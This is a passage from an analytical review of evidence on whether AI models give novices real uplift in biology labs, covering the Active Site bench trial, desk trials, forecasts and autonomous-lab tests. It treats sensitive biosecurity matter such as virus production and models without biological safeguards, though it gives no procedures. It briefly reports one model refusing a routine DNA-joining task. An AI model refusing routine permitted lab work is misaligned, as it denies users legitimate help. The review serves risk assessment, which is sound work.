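The small effect is therefore not evidence that safeguards work. We also cannot estimate from this trial how much the safeguards would have reduced novices' success, because it had no third group using the same models with the classifiers on. Such a group might have done just as well as the group with the classifiers off, since most questions about growing cells or using a pipette are ordinary laboratory questions. It might also have done worse than the control group if its members had wasted time on blocked requests.

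The result suggests that a model can answer freely and still add little to a novice's success in the laboratory, so a low refusal rate on a chat-level test is not enough to establish uplift.

### What the trial left out

Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy equipment, obtain materials or connect the separate tasks into one project. The team had also simplified some tasks, especially molecular cloning. Success in the trial therefore does not show that someone could carry out a complete project alone. These omissions also make it hard to estimate uplift for a whole project. It could be larger than in the trial if AI helps with planning and logistics, or smaller if the extra obstacles stop nearly everyone with or without AI.

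The results for individual tasks are also weaker evidence because participants chose how to divide their time and could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. If AI helped more people succeed at cell culture, more people with AI would have been able to attempt virus production, even if AI did not help with virus production itself. The 18.2% and 11.8% success rates for virus production therefore combine any effect of AI on that task with any effect on cell culture. The comparison for all three core tasks avoids this problem because it counts only participants who completed all three.

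One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), stresses that the trial directly tested only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work otherwise beyond their reach. It did not test whether AI helps experts, or teams of experts working on something new. The co-author also argues that it is still unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. For instance, participants had only a short time to learn to use the models well, and others may later build tools that make the same models more useful.

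### Smaller effects than at the desk

In mid-2025 the same generation of models appeared to help novices far more with written work. In the desk trial by Zhang and colleagues, whose participants also used o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, novices with AI had about four times the odds of answering correctly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect when it asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recreating a virus. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using only the internet.

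| Trial and outcome | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: correct answers to biology tasks | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | about 3.4 |
| AISI: writing a feasible protocol | 4.7 (2.8–7.9) | not published |
| Hong and colleagues: success at cell culture | about 1.8 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Hong and colleagues: success at all three core tasks | about 0.78 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The two odds ratios for the laboratory trial are calculated from its counts of successes and failures. Putting all the results on the same scale removes one source of confusion, but the outcomes are still very different. Answering a question correctly may take a few minutes, while success at the core tasks took weeks and required every stage to go right. Because the participants also differed, the odds ratios of 4.16 at the desk and 0.78 at the bench are not a sound basis for converting desk results into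 bench results.

Even so, the gap is probably real. The confidence intervals for the effects in both desk trials lie well above 1, while those for the bench trial's main result and pooled estimate do not. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on the two trials published in February, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to assess AI biosecurity risk empirically. They are most informative together, because a reader who saw only the desk trial would expect a much larger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

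News coverage has sometimes blurred this distinction. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI makes a non-expert almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol, and that AISI tested this in a real laboratory. The underlying figure, 4.7, is an odds ratio. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 54% of the AI group did, a success rate 2.7 times as high. In the laboratory, AISI checked whether selected AI-generated protocols were feasible. This supports its scoring system, but does not show that the novices could have carried out the protocols they wrote.

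Transformer also reports AISI's finding that beginners can do difficult laboratory work with help from a language model. This may well be true, but it is not yet a measure of uplift because it doesn't include a success rate for people without AI. In the Active Site trial, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks both with and without AI. AISI plans to publish more of its research on how people use models in the laboratory, and figures for a control group would make the finding much easier to interpret.

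### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier and much smaller study gave a more favourable result for AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

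On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. (The paper's text gives one new success without AI on the second attempt, but its results table lists two, which matches the total of three.) Laboratory analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without it.

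The risk ratio is therefore 3.0 after one attempt, 1.3 after two and 1.5 for confirmed protein. None of these ratios is reliable with only five people in each group. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed on their first attempt, chance alone would put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. The researchers call their results consistent with uplift but do not claim to have demonstrated it.

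Experts also helped participants who were stuck, for example by working with them on another prompt or giving brief guidance before a second attempt. This let the researchers observe more of the process, which suited a pilot, but it makes the final success rates a poor guide to what either group could have done alone. The help may also explain part of the control group's improvement between the two attempts.

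The Los Alamos team concluded that its task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most of the control group eventually finished it. The team recommends tasks that very few people can complete without AI, but such tasks may also be too hard for people with AI. In the Active Site trial, hardly anyone completed the core tasks with or without AI, which makes uplift as hard to detect as when almost everyone succeeds. Dividing the work into stages, which the Los Alamos team also recommends, is a better solution. Under the team's proposal, people could attempt each stage even if they had failed the one before, so an early mistake would not hide how AI could help them later.

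The two teams disagree more fundamentally about what such studies are for. The Los Alamos researchers argue that people and circumstances vary too much for tests of statistical significance to make sense, and that researchers should mainly describe how AI changes what people do and which mistakes they make. Close observation can explain a result better than a success rate can, but without a large control group, an observer can't tell whether a novice who succeeded with AI would have succeeded anyway. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the control group succeeded at cell culture without any AI.

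### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks:

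| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Most forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much AI would help. The combined forecast implies a gap of 15 percentage points between novices with and without AI. That is more than twice the upper end of the trial's confidence interval, so noise in the trial does not explain the error.

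The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, although they know the work best. Perhaps experts forget how hard basic laboratory work is for a beginner. But their forecasts also imply the smallest relative benefit from AI, a ratio of about 1.3, which is very close to the Bayesian estimate for the core tasks. The superforecasters' ratio was 2. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and there were only 17 virologists, so these results are weak evidence about who predicts such trials best.

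Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change seems reasonable, since novices' laboratory skills are only one of many things that affect the risk.

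The forecasters did think a different result would matter. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold uplift in the trial to go with roughly double the risk. These are opinions about an event with no good historical record, so they are more useful as evidence of how informed people would interpret a trial than as estimates of the risk itself.

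### Repeating the trial with newer models

After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only slow improvement. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The 2026 forecast looks low to me. Models have improved quickly since the summer of 2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues, who reviewed the trial's transcripts in November 2026, think newer models could produce greater uplift because they avoid some of the earlier models' mistakes. However, they base that prediction on the quality of the advice, not on results from people in a laboratory.

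There appears to be no published bench trial of models released in 2026. METR's article proposes repeating such trials about twice a year, and the Active Site team also wants to repeat its own. A repeat of the same size could detect a large jump, such as the fivefold uplift in the forecasters' hypothetical example, but would probably miss a smaller one. If the control group's success rate stayed at 6.6% and the AI group's was 11%, a trial would need roughly 500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Easier tasks or a longer trial would raise the success rates and reduce that number, and researchers can now use the 2025 results to choose realistic tasks and trial lengths.

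## Why high test scores did not become laboratory success

In mid-2025 the best AI models outscored most virologists on written troubleshooting questions. Yet novices who used those models in the Active Site trial completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. This gap has three main possible explanations: the novices lacked the hands-on skill to carry out good advice, the models gave bad advice, or the novices failed to get the good advice the models could have given.

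Each explanation predicts something different. If the obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill, better models would add little until people had more practice. If the advice was wrong, a better model could raise success rates quickly. If the novices asked poor questions, the 2025 models might have helped more had the novices been better trained to use them. More than one explanation can be true, and the trial's records contain some evidence on each.

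### Hands-on skill

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report on the Los Alamos pilot, starts from the premise that untrained people more often lack skill than knowledge. Some of the Active Site results fit this view. In exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that techniques such as judging cell health by eye are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. However, the survey compared YouTube with each AI model separately, so the AI group may have divided its votes among several chatbots.

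The results for individual tasks fit less well with the idea that hands-on skill was the main limit on AI's usefulness. If it were, AI should have helped least with the most manual work, but the best evidence of uplift came from cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling and visual judgement. In molecular cloning, where participants had to do a good deal of computer analysis before starting the laboratory work, the AI group was ahead at the intermediate steps but did not finish the task more often.

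Beginners also learned some manual skills faster than specialists might expect. Over the 39 sessions, which totaled 156 hours (about four weeks of full-time work), 55% of the control group succeeded at cell culture without a teacher or AI. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that cell culture is hard to learn without a mentor.

A lack of skill also affected both groups. It can explain why so few people finished the core tasks, and Active Site attributes the low success rates to the difficulty of the tasks, the short time and the participants' inexperience. It explains less well why the AI group did no better than the control group, because good advice should still have helped with the parts of the work that needed no manual skill.

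### Wrong advice

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of one such part. Before starting the laboratory work for molecular cloning, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied list and decide how to combine them. They could do this on a computer. The team picked this step because later success depended on it, a model with enough context should have been able to get it right, and participants' notebooks recorded what they had used.

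In the original analysis, few people in the AI group seemed to have trouble with this step. Sixty of the 77 participants requested materials, and the analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to complete the task, for an apparent hands-on success rate of 12/56, or 21%. These figures suggest that most people knew what to use but failed at the lab work.

But a request counted as correct if it included the right materials, even if the participant had also asked for wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks, they found that many of these people had then used the wrong materials in the laboratory. The team therefore recoded each person by what they had used in their last attempt:

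| Stage | People who reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

Twenty-seven people used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method, so 31 people made a final attempt that could not have worked however skilled they were. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed and 12 succeeded. Their success rate of 41% was about twice the original success rate.

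Rodriguez and colleagues say that the hands-on success rate could be "as high as" 41%, because nobody knows how the other 31 people would have done with the right plan. The rate among the 60 people who requested materials would be 20% (12 / 60) if all 31 had still failed in the laboratory, and 41% if they had done as well as the 29 who chose correctly. A rate above 41% would require the people who chose wrongly to be better at laboratory work than those who chose correctly, which seems unlikely because patience and attention to detail help with both tasks.

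Counting only the last attempt may also inflate the figure. Someone who started with the right materials, failed for lack of hands-on skill and then switched to the wrong materials would count as having chosen wrongly. The sample is also small, with 12 successes among 29 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

A wrong choice recorded in a notebook doesn't prove that a model gave a wrong answer, because the participant might have ignored good advice or never asked. Judging by the chat logs, bad advice was a likely cause in many cases. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often recommended the wrong materials for this task, although the models' step-by-step instructions for cell culture were usable.

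These counts cover only the AI group. The control group had to make the same choices, and 14 of its 76 members completed the task without AI. The counts show that the AI group could have done much better at this step, but not whether the models made it easier or harder than with the internet alone. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group made its first request for materials sooner than the control group, but that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

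The models made these consequential mistakes even though they had outscored experts. One of the strongest models in the trial, o3, beat most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test but still got more than half of the questions wrong. A novice who relies on such a model needs correct advice, and outscoring specialists on a hard test doesn't guarantee that.

### Did the novices ask badly?

The novices used the models often, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, but individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though the true share could be lower because they could not count images sent to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the tokens. A photograph can reveal a problem that a beginner doesn't know how to describe,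 so participants who sent none may have missed useful help.

In cell culture, the only hard task with enough successes for Hong and colleagues to check, participants who used the models more were not more likely to succeed, whether use was measured by the amount of text or the number of images. This is evidence against the explanation that the models were helpful but some people used them too little. Hong and colleagues suggest that using a model well may take more skill at prompting than participants had gained from four hours of general training.

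This is weak evidence, partly because the estimates are imprecise. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. People also chose how much to use the models. Someone whose cells keep dying will probably ask more questions than someone with healthy cells, which could hide a real benefit.

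Between the second week of the trial and the last, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI group was probably not just tired of the work. Participants could have been disappointed because the models answered badly or because they themselves asked bad questions.

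Novices can get useful answers from a model when someone else has written the question. In the desk trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants using some of the same models did much better than the control group on most of the written tests. They could paste an expert's question into a chatbot, whereas a participant in a laboratory has to work out what to ask.

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five newer AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to a point where the laboratory had made a decision, and asked them what to do next. (This test, from the company Gamow Labs, is different from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.) It contains 20 decisions, each with 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well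 but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

An expert might include such a hint in the question without thinking about it, but a novice would not know what to include. A model can therefore have the right knowledge and still give a novice the wrong advice. The LabBench scores are rough because each agent tried each task only once and the laboratory's actual decision may not have been the only sensible one. Still, they suggest that the models of late 2026 still have this problem.

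Written tests can hide this problem by presenting tidy evidence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI built it partly because existing tests use images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

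### Better advice from newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that they handle poor prompts much better. The improvement with poor prompts may matter as much as the reduction in mistakes, because beginners need less skill to use a model that can infer what they mean.

Other RAND work is consistent with this. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. The paper found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which in theory are the ones relevant to real-world risk.

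Better advice does not by itself establish uplift, which is measured by comparing people with and without the model. The reanalysis figures allow a rough estimate of how much perfect advice on this one step could have changed the result. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had ended up with a workable plan. If the 31 who went wrong had still failed in the laboratory, 12 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task (16%). If those 31 had succeeded at the same 41% rate as the other 29, about 25 would have completed it (32%). The control group's rate was 18%, so the risk ratio for molecular cloning would lie between about 0.85 and 1.75, compared with 0.85 in the actual trial.

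Perfect advice on this step might therefore have changed nothing, or it might have raised the AI group's success rate well above the control group's. The calculation leaves out the 17 people who never requested materials, and a better model might have helped some of them start. It also covers only molecular cloning, one of the three core tasks. Better planning for cloning would not have improved virus production, which had a success rate of 18% in the AI group.

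### Reading transcripts as a form of evaluation

The reanalysis also demonstrates a kind of test that falls between a benchmark and a new trial. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Once the main result is known, researchers can still use the trial's chat logs and notebooks to find out where people went wrong. For molecular cloning, they could use the notebooks to tell a bad plan from poor lab technique, at least for the last attempt, which they could not do from the success rate alone.

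The main difficulty is finding the errors. In its article, METR asks how researchers can find a model's wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation. Rodriguez and colleagues made this manageable by starting with a step that had a known right answer. Many laboratory questions have no such answer on record. If a participant described some cells and the model said they looked healthy, someone reading the transcript a year later cannot check whether they did.

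Choosing a step with a known answer also limits what the results can show. The team expected AI to be particularly useful for this step, which is part of the only task where the AI group had a lower success rate than the control group. Errors in this step may have been more common or more damaging than errors elsewhere in the trial. The results therefore don't show that bad advice also caused half of the failures in cell culture or virus production.

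Old transcripts can also provide realistic questions for testing new models. These questions are often vague and omit details, unlike those in expert-written benchmarks, so they better reflect what a novice would experience. But each question in a conversation depends partly on the previous answer. If the model had given better advice on the first day, the participant would have asked something different on the second, and the transcript cannot show what would have happened next.

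### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Before the reanalysis, some commentators took the trial's result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, while others thought the 2025 models were too weak. The argument over tacit knowledge predates chatbots. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that people have claimed since the 1980s that technology is making biological weapons easy to produce, and argues that each wave of these claims has overestimated what written information can do.

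Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from the history of weapons programmes. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new site, the staff received extensive instructions and samples but still needed five years. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the original institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took years of testing. The missing knowledge was partly personal, built up through practice and sometimes unconscious, and partly communal, spread across a team so that no single member had all of it.

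On this view, AI produces more written information but does not remove the real obstacle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that novices can't tell whether a model's advice is right, and that even error-free instructions would not give them laboratory skill or the ability to adapt to local conditions.

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, writing in October 2026, object to treating expert judgement and basic laboratory skill as a single barrier. They argue that beginners can learn the basics quickly, that training material is widely available, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They also argue that some expertise is hard to acquire but unnecessary for causing harm. Safety assessors should therefore identify which skills a dangerous outcome requires, since the simplest routes may need only the basic ones.

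*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND at the end of 2025, similarly warns that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Brent and McKelvey discuss a lone extremist who taught himself difficult chemistry, and report conversations in which, in their judgement, three 2024 models gave accurate guidance on producing a virus. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, likewise lists AI's ability to substitute for "previously tacit knowledge" among the most immediate risks.

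Brent and McKelvey's conversations seem to conflict with the Active Site transcripts, in which newer models often gave novices bad advice. The users' expertise may explain the difference. Brent and McKelvey knew enough to judge whether an answer was accurate, and people with that knowledge usually also know what to ask. Their conversations are good evidence of what a model could tell a well-informed user in 2024, but weaker evidence that a beginner would have received the same guidance or could have carried it out.

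The two sides disagree partly because they define "tacit" knowledge differently. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the term for knowledge that people cannot put into words, so by definition a chatbot cannot supply it. Jia and colleagues use it for knowledge that is difficult to document or teach, which includes expert judgement that nobody has yet written down. AI could plausibly supply some of that. The two sides also discuss different tasks. The Soviet example concerns the industrial production of a weapon, and evidence that this is very hard doesn't settle the question Jia and colleagues discuss, which is whether a non-expert could complete the laboratory work needed to produce a pathogen.

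The bench trial partly supports each side. The cell culture results support Jia and colleagues, because more than half of the control group taught themselves a skill that specialists consider hard to learn alone. On the other hand, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even though the organisers had supplied a laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

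The failures of the 31 people with unworkable plans also partly support each side. A correct written answer could have solved the step where they failed, so their failures are poor evidence that a lack of manual skill stopped them. But they also didn't notice that their plans were wrong, which is the weakness Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects in people who rely on AI without expertise. If models made fewer mistakes, users would have fewer to notice. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, by RAND's Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), also found that AI agents can begin to operate specialist biology software, which could lower the expertise needed for computer work. Automation might also replace some manual work. A more accurate plan would have changed little for the 17 people who had a workable plan and still failed, but a model that was better at diagnosing mistakes might have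 helped them on the next attempt.

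## Tests of agents, laboratory robots and simulated laboratories

Participants in the Active Site trial had to turn a model's advice into laboratory work by hand. An agent can take over some of that work by writing the program that moves a robot's pipette, reading an instrument's output and choosing the next experiment. Several groups have tested AI systems on these tasks in simulators, on single robots and in laboratories with many connected instruments.

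### Scoring by product

In an agent test, testers give the model a goal and tools, such as a place to run code, web search or control of a machine, and the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. The testers then check a product instead of the text of a reply, for example by testing whether a program runs, whether it would move the right liquids, or whether the finished sample contains the right DNA.

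Checking a product is usually stricter than grading an answer. A grader might give most of the marks to a written plan with one wrong volume, but a robot would dispense that volume and the experiment might fail. If a job takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, it will finish only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of jobs. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better, so these tests also measure error correction, which a single written reply can't show.

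SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes ReproBAIT, a test in which an agent reads published papers about a biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, in some cases beating the published results. These scores are stronger evidence of skill than correct answers to questions about such tools would be. But OpenAI never released that version, and the work took place entirely on a computer.

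### Programming a laboratory robot

ABC-Bench, the agent benchmark by Liu and colleagues, includes a task closer to laboratory work. The agent must write a program that makes a low-cost liquid-handling robot join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure in molecular biology. The agent can run code, search the web and try the program in the robot maker's simulator. An automatic checker then tests whether the program runs and whether it uses the right materials, volumes and incubation.

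Nine human experts, working without AI, averaged 0.20 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly in all ten of their runs, and all eight models in the study beat the median expert.

The experts had doctorates in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of practical molecular biology and at least two years of Python. Most people with that training could probably join DNA by hand, but the test asked them to program a robot to do it, and the stated entry requirements did not include experience with laboratory robots. Some of their errors were biological and others were faulty program logic, although the researchers corrected simple typing errors in the code before scoring it. The experts may also have run short of time, since they spent 175 hours on roughly 35 attempts across the whole benchmark, an average close to the five-hour limit.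 The result therefore shows that current models can program this robot much better than a biologist who codes and has five hours to do it, but it is weaker evidence that the models know more about joining DNA.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's programs worked on a real robot. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, an older model by the time they published. A human assistant gave it the instructions for a commercial kit, webcam photographs of the robot's deck, and a list of the contents and starting concentrations at each position. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. If the program failed to load, the assistant sent back the exact error message and asked for a revision. Once the program loaded, the assistant ran it without changes.

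All three physical experiments produced the intended DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing. Three runs are too few to estimate reliability, because a system that worked half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three. But the results show that the skill can carry over from a computer test to a real sample.

The model did better with the real robot than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues suggest that it didn't always check its work thoroughly in the simulator, whereas the physical procedure forced it to fix every error before the robot would run. Once it saw an error message, it consistently fixed the error on the first attempt. If that explanation is right, the simulated score understated what the model could do with help from someone who only had to copy and paste. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the physical experiments used a different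 robot from the same maker, and the photographs and kit instructions may have made the job easier.

Of the eight models, only GPT-5.4 refused any runs of the robot task. Joining DNA is routine in legitimate laboratories, so a sensible safeguard would usually allow it, even if it were strict about openly dangerous questions.

### GPT-5 and Red Queen Bio

A model can also direct an experiment while people do the physical work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. The researchers asked GPT-5 to improve a standard method for putting a gene into bacteria. They used a harmless gene for a fluorescent protein and measured how many bacterial colonies with the correct DNA they got from a fixed amount of starting material.

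GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations of the procedure's first stage in each of five rounds, 44 in total. Scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, and the best results went into the prompt for the next round. The researchers used standard prompt wording and gave the model no scientific advice. In a separate round, GPT-5 proposed 13 changes to the second stage, in which the bacteria take up the DNA. The best first-stage change raised efficiency 2.6-fold, the best second-stage change raised it 36-fold, and the two together raised it 79-fold.

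Scientists did all the physical work in these rounds and GPT-5 contributed the ideas, although Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) credits the model with the laboratory work. The most original idea was to add two proteins that, to OpenAI's knowledge, nobody had combined in a laboratory method, and it produced the 2.6-fold gain. The much larger gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the cells. OpenAI doesn't expect the new first-stage method to compete with the simpler standard one for most uses.

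Choosing the best of many attempts can also exaggerate progress. The scientists measured each variation only once in the first screen. If none of the 44 variations had any effect and single measurements typically varied by 30%, the best of them would still look about 1.7 times as good as the standard method by chance. Red Queen Bio and OpenAI guarded against this by retesting the top eight, and many showed smaller effects than they had in the first screen. The final figures come from three repeat experiments, so chance is unlikely to explain a 79-fold gain.

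How much a 79-fold gain in efficiency helps a scientist depends on whether low efficiency was the obstacle. Someone who needs one correct colony and already gets 50 has little use for 4,000, but someone building a collection of many thousands of gene variants might have a great deal of use for them.

The project also included a robot that takes instructions in plain English. The researchers had both people and the robot run the standard method and one of GPT-5's first-round improvements. The improved method was 2.39 times as efficient as the standard one when people ran it and 2.13 times as efficient when the robot did, so the robot's ratio was 89% of the human one. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did with either method. As a hypothetical example, people might have gone from 1,000 colonies to 2,390 while the robot went from 100 to 213.

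The robot could therefore show which method was better, but it was much worse at making the product. OpenAI's list of remaining work includes reproducing the subtleties of handling cells by hand and making liquid handling and temperature control more precise. This is some evidence that manual skill matters, even though a machine has now taken over part of the work.

### A laboratory that ran 36,000 tests

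OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated the physical work as well. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's fully automated cloud laboratory, which researchers can use remotely. They aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, in which scientists make a protein in a mixture of cell components instead of in living cells.

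The system cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27%. If both figures use the same reference point, the higher yield alone would lower the cost per gram by about 21% (1 − 1/1.27). The rest of the saving would have to come from a cheaper mixture, costing about 76% as much per litre as the earlier one (0.60 × 1.27).

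According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the system tested more than 36,000 different mixtures in two months. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford University produced the earlier result, called the improvement "a pretty big deal". Yunxin Joy Jiao of OpenAI recalled that when the first results arrived, both teams were somewhat surprised that the system had made any protein.

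People still chose the problem and the measure of success, and built the facility that could run 600 tests a day. The headline comparison is with a benchmark from another laboratory, so it combines the contributions of the model, the robots and the number of tests. Scientists or a conventional search program might have found a similar improvement with the same robots. To isolate GPT-5's contribution, the companies would have to give scientists and a conventional search program the same laboratory and the same number of tests.

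The people closest to the system were also experts. Reshma Shetty, a Ginkgo co-founder and one of the paper's senior authors, told NPR that using AI had fundamentally changed how she practises science (Riddle, 2026, *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*). The system may make such researchers much faster, but their experience is a poor guide to whether a beginner could direct it.

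### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, covers more of the process. Its developers described it in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and different agents search the literature, choose materials, design the procedure, write the code, run the instruments and analyse the results, then adjust the next attempt. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), a report in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, explains that earlier autonomous laboratories usually relied on experts to configure the instruments and set the workflow in advance. The AutoDNA team instead gave the agents a plain-language description of what each instrument can do and a standard way to use it.

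In the longest demonstration, the laboratory used 11,382 hardware operations to convert digital information into DNA, store it, sequence it and recover the information exactly. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) also reports that the system's yields in making DNA were comparable to those experts had achieved through optimisation, and that it ran several procedures at once 3.2 times as fast.

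Exact recovery is an unusually clear result, because the recovered file either matches the original or doesn't. It also shows that the system can keep many instruments working together for a long time. If a single failed operation ruined the whole cycle, the failure rate would have to be below about 1 in 16,000 for the system to have an even chance of finishing. The true rate could be higher, because DNA storage methods normally include redundancy that lets software correct errors. Other laboratory work may tolerate fewer errors.

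The laboratory also needed a lot of human help. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people built and configured it, prepared the materials, restocked supplies, stepped in after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. AutoDNA's results therefore have little bearing on cell culture and virus production, two of the three core tasks in the Active Site trial.

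Turner's main point is that a person can request an experiment from such a laboratory without the expertise to do it, because the people who built and run the system have supplied that expertise. This could give more people access to useful research, but also lower a barrier to dangerous work. The paper did not test whether novices could do dangerous work with the system or measure how much it would help them.

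Researchers also disagree about how much people should supervise the work. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks told *Nature* that AutoDNA's users can't keep track of an experiment once it starts. Haibo Chen, one of the system's developers, replied that such a laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan in which people authorise experiments and can pause them. AutoDNA currently checks its instrument code in a simulation before running it, which can catch mistakes such as measuring a sample before loading it. James Zou argues in a commentary published with the paper that preventing such mistakes is different from preventing misuse, and that laboratories should screen proposed experiments before running them.

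### When the product is in dispute

The best-known chemistry case shows that product scores need checking too. The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, combines robots with an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials by itself within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned the materials.

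A test that scores the product is only as reliable as the method used to identify it. In ABC-Bench, the team could sequence the DNA and compare it letter by letter with the intended sequence. Chemists often have to infer what a new solid is from indirect measurements, which may fit several interpretations. If the same automated system makes the material and interprets the measurements, one mistake can make a failed experiment look like a success. An independent check then matters more than additional automated runs.

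The A-Lab makes new materials, so we can infer little about chemical weapons from its successes or its problems. No comparable published test measures how much an automated chemistry laboratory helps its users.

### A simulated laboratory

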